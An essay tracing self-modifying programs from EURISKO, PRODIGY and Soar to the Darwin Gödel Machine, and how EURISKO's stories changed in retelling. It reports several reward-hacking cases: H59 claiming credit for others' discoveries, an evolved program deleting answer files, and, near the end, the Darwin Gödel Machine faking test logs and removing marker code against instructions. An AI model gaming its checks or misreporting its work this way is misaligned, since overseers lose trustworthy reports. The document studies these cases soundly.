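EURISKO collected examples of EQ and EQUAL and correctly conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. One of its heuristics then suggested speeding up EQUAL by trying EQ first. To Lenat's surprise, this worked. EQUAL should already have been fast when both arguments were the same object, since there is then nothing to compare. Interlisp-D, the version for Xerox machines, had a fault that made EQUAL slow in this case, and its maintainers fixed it immediately.

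EURISKO next searched its own code for places to replace EQUAL with EQ. This occasionally helped, but most of the replacements caused bugs, because code that needed to recognize copies no longer could. EURISKO discovered something similar about two functions that join lists. APPEND copies the first list before adding the second, whereas NCONC saves time by attaching the second list to the end of the first. If X is (1 2) and Y is (3 4), both return (1 2 3 4), but after NCONC, X itself has become (1 2 3 4), which may break other code that uses X. From EQ and NCONC, EURISKO formed the concept of functions that are fast but dangerous, a concept Lenat considered useful for any Interlisp programmer.

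EURISKO discovered atoms, the items that Lisp does not treat as lists, by studying cases where EQUAL and EQ agree. Lisp programs use an operation called CDR to get the rest of a list after its first element. Atoms have no such remainder, and overwriting what the system stores in its place can damage Lisp itself, on which EURISKO ran. After discovering atoms, EURISKO could do this, and Lenat found it hard to prevent.

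EURISKO also made tests more general by deleting conditions, which often caused errors when a later condition depended on an earlier one. In the test "x is a list, and the first element of x is A", for example, "x is a list" must come first because it keeps the program from looking for the first element of a number. EURISKO concluded that deleting a condition is promising only when the order of the conditions joined by AND does not matter.

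The most ambitious edits were to the program's control code. These edits always produced bugs, which Lenat blamed on the program's inadequate understanding of programming and learning.

Storing the control code as units turned out to have other uses. Because EURISKO kept average running times for its functions, it could detect when it might be stuck in an endless loop. It also flagged many new heuristics whose quick test took longer than their slow one.

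### From sixty lines to three

Lenat compared large programs to structures in an unstable balance, in which almost any random change causes an error. The long blocks of Lisp in his early heuristics had the same weakness. The program could edit any part of them, and it had no information about the purpose of the line it was changing.

Over several years he split these blocks into many specialized slots. For example, many heuristics ended by printing a message, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands there. By the time of *The Nature of Heuristics*, over a hundred kinds of slot had proved useful. The average length of the code in a slot fell from about 60 lines to three.

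EURISKO's information about what the code was for probably mattered as much as the code's length. The program could predict that code in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts would consist of commands that created units, and would take about ten seconds per unit. EURISKO also added its own slots, about one for every seven new heuristics. One, If-Identity, was for new functions that turned out to return their input unchanged.

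Success was still uncommon. In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None of the 11 was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

The heuristics in the March 1981 log already had specialized slots, and EURISKO made 42 edited copies of H1 in its first 217 tasks.

| What the edit changed | Copies |
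|---|---|
| The label or description in English | 8 |
| The message to the user, or when to print it | 7 |
| The Worth | 7 |
| The list of H1's specialized versions | 4 |
| The class of things to which H1 belonged | 3 |
| The conjectures or tasks that H1 produced | 8 |
| The conditions under which H1 applied | 5 |

Only the edits in the last two rows, which cover 13 copies, directly affect what H1 proposes or when. Even some of those changed little more than the name of the slot that held a label. Lenat made this run fairly early, with a small set of heuristics, so it may understate how well the method worked later. Still, it shows that an edited heuristic can keep working without getting any better. When EURISKO later turned to H5, the heuristic that specialized units by altering random slots, H1 and nearly all its copies proposed specializing it. The program then worked through 28 of these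 tasks in a row, one from H1 and the rest from its copies.

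## PRODIGY and Soar: correct new rules that slowed the program down

EURISKO made many of its new heuristics by random edits, and most of these, unsurprisingly, were no improvement. Two other problem solvers of the 1980s, PRODIGY and Soar, added rules to themselves much more safely. Each new rule generalized reasoning the program had just carried out, so it was as reliable as the program's existing knowledge, but some of these rules still made the programs slower.

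The researchers had good reason to expect new rules to speed the program up, because a program that has worked out why a choice fails should not have to work it out again. Segre, Elkan and Russell (1991) point out in *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL* that PRODIGY's method, explanation-based learning, gives a program no new knowledge of its subject. It changes only how the program searches, so its main possible benefit is speed, which lets the program solve problems sooner or solve more of them in the time allowed.

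### How PRODIGY learned from its choices

PRODIGY was a planner that used means-ends analysis, as GPS had. In *Book Review*, Zito-Wolf (1991) describes PRODIGY's learning component, the subject of a 1988 book by Steven Minton. PRODIGY repeatedly chose a point in the search to continue from, a goal to pursue there, an operator to use and the objects to apply it to. Control rules could select, reject or prefer an option in each choice.

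To learn new control rules, PRODIGY picked out instructive choices from the record of a problem it had worked on. *Explanation based learning* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1989) lists successful decisions, failures that wasted effort and unforeseen conflicts between goals. PRODIGY then used its descriptions of the subject and of its own workings to prove that the choice had to turn out as it did. The new rule kept only the facts that the proof needed.

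HACKER's tower, with A on B and B on C, illustrates the process. Putting A on B first is a mistake because B then cannot move, and the proof does not depend on the blocks' names or on anything else on the table. The rule would therefore be general: if the goals include X on Y and Y on Z, prefer putting Y on Z first. In such cases PRODIGY preferred one order but did not reject the other, because some conflicts between goals are unavoidable.

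The rule is sound, but every time PRODIGY chooses a goal, it has to check whether the rule applies. With ten pending goals, 90 ordered pairs might fit "X on Y and Y on Z". The check takes time even when no pair fits.

### What a rule is worth

Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, had already stated the condition a rule must meet. The total benefit of applying it has to exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. The difficulty of meeting this condition became known as the utility problem. Minton had raised the concern as early as 1985, and PRODIGY dealt with it by estimating a value for each rule:

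utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average matching cost

Suppose a rule takes 15 milliseconds to check on every step, applies on 5 percent of steps and saves 200 milliseconds each time it applies. It saves an average of 10 milliseconds per step, so the program runs 5 milliseconds slower per step. Over 1,000 steps it loses five seconds, even though the rule has never been wrong. The program would instead run 5 milliseconds faster per step if the rule applied twice as often, or 2 milliseconds faster if the check took only 8. The rule's value depends on which problems the program is given and how the rule's conditions are written, as well as on whether the rule is correct.

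PRODIGY first simplified the conditions of each new rule to make them faster to check. It then monitored the rule while solving more problems, and deleted it if checking it took more time than it was estimated to save. According to Zito-Wolf, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20 percent of the rules it generated.

Minton tested PRODIGY on several hundred randomly generated problems in stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY learned rules from selected training problems, only evaluated them during a settling phase, and then faced test problems of gradually increasing difficulty. It solved the test problems two to three times faster than it had without learning, and came close to the speed it reached with rules that people had written. Minton also found that simplifying rules and deleting rules were both critical. The experiments show that explanation-based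 learning can work, but that learning correct rules and keeping them all was not enough.

Most of the useful rules came from failures and conflicts rather than successes. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) argues that the program's results depended on whether it could find nonrecursive explanations, which don't repeat the same argument within themselves. The explanation of how to clear a block with a pile on top is recursive, because the program first has to clear the next block up, and so on. A rule learned from a pile of three therefore fits only piles of three, and the program needs another rule for piles of four. A failure often has a short explanation that doesn't depend on the height of the pile.

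### Where measuring went wrong

*COMPOSER*, a paper on a later method, criticizes PRODIGY for estimating some quantities from a single example and for judging each rule as if the others did not affect it. Even with its utility checks, PRODIGY could end up with a planner up to ten times slower.

Treating rules separately is risky because their savings can overlap. Suppose two rules apply on the same 10 percent of steps, and each would save the same 200 milliseconds there, an average of 20 per step. Checking each rule takes 15 milliseconds on every step. Either rule alone saves a net 5 milliseconds per step, so both pass the test. Together they still save only 20 milliseconds but take 30 to check, so the program loses 10 milliseconds per step. *COMPOSER* therefore defines a rule's value relative to the planner that will use it, including the rules already there.

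Zito-Wolf raised a related worry, that useless rules could reduce the savings PRODIGY attributed to good ones. This is the credit assignment problem again, with time as the reward. The review also noted that Minton had ordered the training problems by difficulty because PRODIGY learned better rules from simple examples, but a program in practical use may not receive its problems in that order. *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge*, which Minton later wrote with Etzioni, argues that the method often keeps irrelevant features of its training examples, which would make a rule apply less often and so reduce its utility.

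### How Soar turned subgoals into rules

Soar, the successor to GPS, also learned rules from its own problem solving, but it did not measure how useful they were. It kept its long-term knowledge as rules and described the current situation in a separate working memory. In each cycle, Soar compared all the rules with working memory and carried out every rule that matched. The rules could propose moves and rank them. If they did not determine what to do next, Soar set a subgoal of deciding, and it could use all its usual methods to reach it.

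Once Soar had an answer, it stored that answer as a new rule, called a chunk. Suppose that while working on a subgoal, Soar derives G from facts A and B, H from C and D, and I from E and F, then combines H and I into the answer J. It traces J back through H and I to C, D, E and F, which were there before the subgoal arose, and stores the chunk "if C, D, E and F, then J". The chunk leaves out A and B because J did not depend on them. In later situations that match, Soar gets J at once, without the subgoal.

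*Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presented chunking as a general learning mechanism. It was the only one Soar had, and it added rules but never changed or deleted any, so a chunk that slowed the program down stayed permanently.

### Fewer steps, more time

Early studies of chunking counted subproblems and steps, and by that measure it helped a great deal. Tambe and Newell (1988) pointed out in *Some Chunks Are Expensive* that these counts left out the time each step took. In a fuller study, *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) measured Soar before and after chunking on small tasks such as sliding-tile puzzles and finding a path across a grid.

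| Task | Reduction in actions | Increase in matching time per action | Total run time before (seconds) | Total run time after (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 times | About 7 times | 28.7 | 34.6 |
| Two queens | 5.2 times | About 17 times | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Grid | 13.5 times | About 17 times | 23.4 | 12.7 |
| Magic square | 6.6 times | About 25 times | 13.9 | 18.7 |
| Water jugs | 9.1 times | About 1.8 times | 21.4 | 3.6 |
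| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | About 1.1 times | 8.5 | 0.8 |

Chunking greatly reduced the number of actions in every task. In the first four, Soar still spent more time matching rules, and the whole run took longer in all but the grid task, where total run time fell by almost half. Matching is only part of a run, and the two measurements seem to come from different runs, since Soar learned 14 chunks in one and 17 in the other.

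Soar slowed down on the magic square with only five chunks, so the cause was not too many stored rules. The Logic Theorist had taken longer to prove theorem 2.48 because its store was full, but in Soar a single rule could slow the program down.

It was also uncommon. Tambe and colleagues found expensive chunks in only these four of the project's several dozen tasks. They took the problem seriously because it meant nobody could guarantee Soar's performance after learning, and the project aimed to build a system that could run without supervision.

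### One rule and 256 paths

The grid task shows how a correct rule can become so slow to match. Soar has to get from one point to another four steps away. At each point it considers the four neighbours and, with some guidance, picks one. That takes four partial matches per step, or 16 for the whole route.

Soar learns a chunk of roughly this form: if the current point is connected to a second point, the second to a third, the third to a fourth, and the fourth to the destination, prefer the move to the second point. This rule is correct and applies to any two points joined by a path of that length. To check it, Soar starts with the 4 neighbours of the current point. Each of those has 4 neighbours, which gives 16 combinations, then 64, then 256, for a total of 340 partial matches in a single step.

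The 256 paths of four steps end at only 25 different points, including nearer ones and the starting point, which a path can reach by doubling back. Soar's matching procedure still had to find every path. It could not stop at the first success or use the heuristics that had kept the original search short, because the search now took place inside the checking of one rule. For a path of ten steps, the original search would need 40 partial matches and the chunk about 1.4 million.

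A chunk is slow to match when it is fairly long and its conditions refer to something that can have several values at once, such as "connected to". Length alone was a minor factor. In the eight-puzzle, chunks had 34 conditions on average because Soar compared tiles in the current position with tiles in the desired one. When the researchers recorded directly whether each tile was in place, the average fell to 22, but matching still took about four times as long per action as before learning.

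The order of the conditions mattered more. Soar ordered them with a quick heuristic, and Tambe and colleagues wrote another program that found the best order. The best order roughly halved the matching time per action in the eight-puzzle, which would have been enough to turn the loss into a gain. Across the four tasks, bad ordering accounted for between half and three quarters of the matching time. But finding the best order for one rule could take up to an hour, and even the best order cannot make matching fast in general, because matching such rules is NP-hard.

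### Whether the timings can be trusted

The importance of ordering supports a complaint by Segre and colleagues that computer time reflects programming details as well as the effect of learning. They also showed how a time limit can create an apparent slowdown or hide a real one. In their invented example, a program attempts five problems with and without learning, and each unsolved problem counts as taking the full time limit.

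| Limit per problem | Total without learning | Total with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Long enough to solve all five | 7.5 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

Learning makes the easy problems slower and the hardest one much faster. A one-second time limit hides most of the benefit, because the hardest problem would have taken 6 seconds without learning but is counted as taking 1. Counting only the problems that both versions solve within the limit doesn't fix this, because it excludes the problems where learning helps most. Etzioni and Etzioni responded with statistical tests that account for times cut off by the limit.

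This objection has little force against the Soar results, which are times for completed tasks. Counting steps instead of seconds can also mislead, in the opposite direction. Segre and colleagues discuss O'Rorke's rebuilt Logic Theorist, which learned from its proofs. O'Rorke limited the number of subproblems the program could generate in each attempt. But the program compared every subproblem with its store of theorems, which grew as it learned. Each subproblem therefore took more work after learning, and counting subproblems hid that extra work.

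### A language that keeps rules cheap

PRODIGY measured its rules and deleted the ones that slowed it down, but this remedy did not suit Soar. Soar could not inspect its own rules, and its designers did not want a fixed piece of code to override the rules. A time limit on matching, for example, might cut off a rule that was controlling a machine at a critical moment.

Tambe and colleagues instead restricted what a rule could express. They allowed each property of an object only one value, so a single "connected to" property could no longer hold all four neighbours of a point in the grid. Each point had separate properties for the neighbours above, below, left and right. The chunk for a four-step route became something like "up, right, up, right", and checking it took 4 partial matches instead of 340. In general, the work of checking a rule now grew only in proportion to its number of conditions.

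After learning, the eight-puzzle took 8.9 seconds instead of 34.6, the magic square 2.7 instead of 18.7, and the grid task 3.1 instead of 12.7.

The restriction made the learned rules less general. A chunk for "up, right, up, right" is no use for a route that goes left, so Soar needs 25 narrow rules to cover what one broad rule had covered. In the experiments it learned 86 chunks for the eight-puzzle instead of 11, and 142 for the grid instead of 17. The researchers chose the extra practice problems by hand to fill the gaps, so the times measure how fast Soar was once it had the rules, but not how long it would take to learn them in ordinary use. The restriction also made tasks more awkward to describe. For example, a programmer could no longer list the blocks on a table as a set and had to link them in a chain.

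The restriction limited the computation each rule required but not the number of rules, and it did not guarantee that any of them would be useful. It still gave a firmer assurance than PRODIGY's estimates. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, a later paper, notes that the usual ways of making learned rules more efficient could not ensure that using a rule would take no more computation than the problem solving it came from. The unrestricted grid chunk needed 340 partial matches, while the search it was learned from needed only 16.

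## How the stories were retold, and which can be checked

Tambe and colleagues published run times for Soar that another laboratory could try to match. Lenat published very little such data about EURISKO, and according to White_Flame he guarded its source code closely. For forty years, most people who wrote about the program relied on Lenat's 1983 paper, on interviews with him or on one another. The stories changed as they spread, sometimes making EURISKO seem more independent or cunning than it does in the paper.

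### How the fleet lost its armour

According to the paper, the main ship of 1981 was slow and heavily armoured, while most of the 1982 fleet was very fast and had no armour. Johnson, who interviewed Lenat for his 1984 article, got this right and explained that EURISKO had rated defence as more important than offence. In 1986 Eric Drexler retold the story in *Engines of Creation*, a book about nanotechnology. His passage, which Munn and colleagues quoted in their email discussion, calls the first fleet "strange-looking" and the second "very different", but gives no details of either.

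By 2009, the ships were no longer described as armoured. *How David Beats Goliath* (Gladwell, 2009), a *New Yorker* article about underdogs, quoted Lenat comparing them to small patrol boats with "absolutely no defense and no mobility".

| Detail | Lenat's 1983 paper | Gladwell's article |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO's main ships in 1981 | Slow, with heavy armour and many small weapons | Immobile and defenceless, with powerful weapons |
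| Number of ships | 96 | "Astronomical", and later "a thousand" |
| Opponents' ships | About 20, with little armour | Various sizes, all well defended |
| Computing | 1,300 hours in all | Ten hours a night for about a month on 100 computers, or some 30,000 hours |
| Lenat's part | Reviewed the results every morning and took 60 percent of the credit | Gave the program no advice |

A reader who posts as jonoff noticed that Gladwell's description of the fleet contradicted Johnson's, and suspected that either Lenat had forgotten the strategy or Johnson had got it wrong. The fleet list that the game's magazine printed in 1981 shows that Johnson was right. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) decodes the list and finds that the 75 main ships were hollowed-out asteroids, which made cheap, well-armoured hulls.

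Lenat probably merged his two fleets in memory. Low mobility fits 1981 and the lack of armour fits 1982. The powerful weapons fit neither year, since both fleets had few or no large weapons according to his 1983 account. The word "small" may also have misled people. EURISKO's main ships were 11,100 tons each, which is small only compared with the 75,000-ton dreadnoughts that Hobby Pages mentions. One commenter there said they had pictured a swarm of fighters.

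The 1983 paper supports part of Gladwell's version. Gladwell quoted Lenat as saying that a single hit would sink a ship but that the fleet had plenty more. In the paper's typical battle, most of the enemy's huge guns sank one ship each in the first exchange. The armour helped against lighter weapons.

Gladwell's account of who did the work is more misleading than the missing armour. Anyone who read only his article would conclude that Lenat typed in the rules and waited for an answer, when in fact he deleted the program's bad ideas every morning. Gladwell argues that outsiders win because they don't know the conventions, and a program running unsupervised suits that argument better.

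EURISKO's title of national champion also needs qualifying. Hobby Pages lists three national contests for the game in 1981, in California, New Jersey and Wisconsin, each with its own winner and no play-off between them. Hobby Pages argues that EURISKO would have beaten the other two winners because their fleets were conventional, which is a reasonable guess. The game's rulebook set rules for the 1981, 1982 and 1983 tournaments in advance, apparently raising the permitted technology level each year. Some of the changes that later accounts describe as a response to EURISKO may therefore have been routine, though a change of technology level would not explain the ban on repairs that Lenat mentioned.

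### Four versions of H59

The story of H59, the heuristic that put its name on other heuristics' discoveries, changed in a different way. Since 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept a public list of specification gaming examples that includes both H59 and the fleets. Its fleet entry follows Gladwell's version, in which the ships are stationary and defenceless. LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in self-improving AI, has a page on EURISKO.

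| Account | What the heuristic signed | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat, 1983 | New conjectures with a high Worth, as one of the discoverers | A Worth of 999 |
| Johnson, 1984 | New concepts with the highest Worth, in the slot for their creator | A rising Worth |
| LessWrong | Other useful heuristics, as their creator | More frequent use |
| Krakovna's list | Valuable items, as their author | Points for a game-playing agent |

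Johnson's version isn't necessarily a mistake, since it might come from something Lenat told him. But it describes a different trick from the one in the 1983 paper, where H59 adds its name to a list that still includes the real discoverers. In the units Lenat printed, the creator's slot holds only one name, so a heuristic that wrote its own name there would probably have erased someone else's.

Krakovna's list is probably wrong to describe a game-playing agent. Lenat added heuristics H61, H62 and H63 to manage simulated battles, and one of the war-game units he printed dates from June 1981. If he numbered heuristics in the order he added them, H59 was older than the work on the game.

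LessWrong's page says that some of EURISKO's heuristics "resembled viruses", but a virus copies itself and, as far as anyone has reported, H59 copied only its name. Johnson wrote that the heuristic had "in effect" learned how to cheat, and that qualifier is easy to lose in a summary.

### A motive for the rule that deleted itself

In his 1984 book chapter *The Expert Systems Phenomenon*, Richard Forsyth retold the story of EURISKO's rule against machine-made heuristics. In his version, EURISKO noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own, so it decided to delete every machine-made rule, and the first one it erased was that rule itself.

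Lenat gave no such motive, though it is plausible. He wrote only that the rule was "one of the first" removed. Forsyth's change improves the joke but hides the possibility that the rule had already done some harm.

Forsyth used the story to illustrate what he called EURISKO's "rudimentary self-consciousness". The program did keep statistics on its own rules, so it monitored itself in a limited sense. But deleting a rule because of its label takes no more awareness than deleting a file because of its date. Johnson left the episode out, although it is the kind of anecdote a journalist would want.

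### A self-improving program

Later writers were more interested in what EURISKO implied about the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, said in 2008 that it "may still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". People often quote the remark without the rest of his argument, which was that EURISKO stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. When LessWrong readers discussed rebuilding the program in 2009, he said he was glad the source code was unpublished, because he thought this line of work led toward general AI but not toward safe AI.

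Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is more careful about credit than most retellings. Its table of game-playing programs rates EURISKO as superhuman "in collaboration with human", which fits Lenat's 60/40 split of the credit between himself and the program. LessWrong's page on EURISKO calls it one of the first recursively self-improving systems, meaning that each improvement helps the program make the next. That description fits the design and, to some extent, the results, since EURISKO did keep a few rules about how to change rules. But it does not extend to the control code, where the program's edits only ever produced bugs.

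### Bugs, inventions, warnings or tall stories

Lenat himself introduced H59 and the self-deleting rule as strange "bugs". He had written a scoring rule that rewarded the wrong thing, a heuristic exposed the mistake, and he repaired it, as happens in every large program. Unlike most bugs, though, this one spread because the program rated it highly, and it rose to the top of the ratings. Lenat also couldn't repair it by correcting a line, and had to give up the idea that EURISKO could rewrite everything in itself.

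EURISKO's work on circuits is better evidence of its creativity than the fleets people usually cite, because a circuit has to obey physics and not just a rulebook. In the 1983 paper, Lenat described a tiny three-dimensional device that uses two metal tiles as inputs and computes two logic functions at once. A channel of electrons forms when either tile is at high voltage, which computes OR, and a channel of positive charges forms when either is low, which computes NAND (true unless both inputs are high). EURISKO found the device by applying heuristics about symmetry, and Lenat used it as a building block for further designs.

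People also contributed much to this invention. EURISKO first worked with regions of semiconductor and electric fields, and it quickly produced well-known components such as the transistor. Lenat explained that these were short expressions in the language he and his colleagues had given it, much as arithmetic had been for AM. James Gibbons, an electronics professor at Stanford, then judged this level of detail too low, and the researchers switched to describing paths of conduction. Even so, only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Johnson reported with some amusement that another find, a memory cell, would have worked best on a Möbius strip, a one-sided band. The invention still looks like a real discovery, but EURISKO made it in a search space that people had reshaped for it.

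Krakovna's list represents a third reading, that the stories were early warnings about badly specified goals, as in Wiener's bottle factory. H59 fits this reading well, because EURISKO had nothing like a motive and still came to favour a rule that contributed nothing. If such a simple program can do this, the cause must be the combination of searching and scoring, and a more capable program would have the same weakness and more ways to exploit it.

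The fleets are a poor fit, because they gave Lenat what he asked for, a win under the printed rules. H59 did no known damage, and Lenat caught it by watching what it did. The H59 story shows that a score can go wrong in this way, but not how often or how badly. The fear that EURISKO's code was itself dangerous has not been borne out either. The code has been public since 2023, and nothing alarming has come of it.

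The most sceptical readers think the stories depend too heavily on Lenat. His account of the fleet changed completely in 25 years, he withheld the code, and he had research funding to attract. Some people who checked the game's rulebooks add that parts of his account were impossible. By their reading, ships could fire only at the enemy, so a damaged ship could not have sunk itself, and a fleet with no working weapons lost automatically, so an unarmed lifeboat could not have forced a draw.

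The second objection may have a simple answer, since the lifeboats in the 1981 list carried missiles, which would have satisfied such a rule. The first is harder to answer, because it concerns 1982 and Hobby Pages could not find that year's fleet. The magazine's list is strong evidence that the 1981 fleet existed and was as odd as Lenat said, but it is no evidence that a program designed it. Munn and colleagues found that the magazine never mentioned a computer and just called the fleet the "most unique". There is no outside record of H59 or the self-deleting rule.

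### Whether anecdotes count as evidence

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues defended this kind of evidence in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They collected first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures by keeping the best performers and altering them. In one account, the researchers scored programs by comparing their output with files of correct answers. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program a perfect score.

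Lehman and colleagues argued that journals have little room for accounts of such events. Researchers treat the events as obstacles, fix them and publish the result they wanted, so the stories are passed on only by word of mouth and pick up errors or are forgotten. Gladwell's version of the fleet story is an example of such errors. Lehman and colleagues therefore had the people who ran the experiments write the stories down, and checked the facts before publishing them. Similar accounts from laboratories with different programs also support one another, unlike repeated retellings of a single account.

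This makes H59 easier to believe, because other researchers have seen similar tricks first-hand, but it does not confirm the details. A collection of surprises also leaves out the runs in which nothing surprising happened, so it cannot show how common surprises are. Lenat met part of the standard by publishing H59 himself within a few years of the event, but he gave readers no code or log to check it against.

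### The code in the Stanford archive

Lenat died in August 2023. That November, White_Flame was discussing AM online and remembered that the 1976 thesis included the program's location. In it, Lenat had named four files and cheerfully advised anyone who wanted to steal AM to take them all. White_Flame searched for the names and found the files, along with EURISKO, in SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's computers. Earlier searches had missed the files because the archive kept them behind a password while Lenat was alive. In recent decades, Lenat had told people who asked for the programs that he no longer had a copy.

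A programmer known as seveno4 has got Lenat's program EURISKO running with almost no changes under Medley, a revived version of the Interlisp system it was written for. The instructions that come with this copy take a few minutes to follow. The user compiles one file, loads it, starts the program and chooses how much it should print.

Nobody seems to have reproduced H59 or either of the fleets. The instructions mention none of them, and no published run shows a heuristic adding its name to other heuristics' discoveries or a winning fleet emerging from simulated battles. So far, people have confirmed only that the program existed and that it runs. This rules out the suspicion that Lenat invented it, but the doubts about particular stories remain.

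H59 would be the easier of the two to look for. If a saved copy of EURISKO's units includes it, anyone could read its conditions and actions to see which of the four versions is right. If it is missing, someone could run the program many times from an early state and watch for a heuristic that gains Worth without doing any work. But failing to find one would mean little if the archived version already includes the protected layer Lenat added to prevent this.

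The fleets are harder to check. Repeating the work would require the complete war-game files and the starting fleet, and the program's random choices would differ every time. Lenat's morning decisions are lost unless he recorded them. A more useful test would be to run the program with nobody pruning its heuristics and see whether it still arrives at many armoured ships with small guns. For AM, the code should show which of the three published routes to the prime numbers the program took. That would test Ritchie and Hanna's complaint that the theory and the program did not match.

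### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Recent self-modifying programs are better documented. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that writes software and can rewrite its own code. It keeps an archive of its own versions. In each round it picks one, has that version propose and make a change to its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a standard set of problems rose from 20 to 50 percent.

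The program sometimes wrote fake records of tests it had not run, and in a separate experiment the researchers tried to stop this. They added markers to the output of real tools so that a checking function could detect the fakes, and asked the program to improve its score on this check. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, although it had been instructed to leave the markers alone. The faking continued, but the checking function no longer had anything to detect.

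This case closely resembles H59. Each program could write to a record that its score depended on, and each ended up with a high score without doing its work any better, because its researchers had protected too little of what the score relied on.

The two cases differ in how the edit came about. H59 most likely arose from a small blind change to another rule, and EURISKO kept it because its rating was high. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a large language model wrote the edits and had been given the instruction about the markers. "Cheating" is therefore a fairer word here than it was for H59, although the edit alone doesn't show what the model was trying to do. The Darwin Gödel Machine could also change less of itself. It could rewrite the code around its language model but not the model itself, whereas EURISKO could at first edit everything, including the code that evaluated it.

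The two cases also differ in what a reader can check. Zhang and colleagues could trace the version that removed the markers back through its ancestors and show which change caused the removal. The same year, the Japanese company Sakana AI, which had helped to develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, announced a system that evolved faster code for graphics processors. This system rewrote other programs rather than itself, but it too found a flaw in the code that scored it, which let some of its programs skip the test for correct answers. Outsiders ran the published programs and found that one was slower than the code it replaced, and the company admitted the problem within days.
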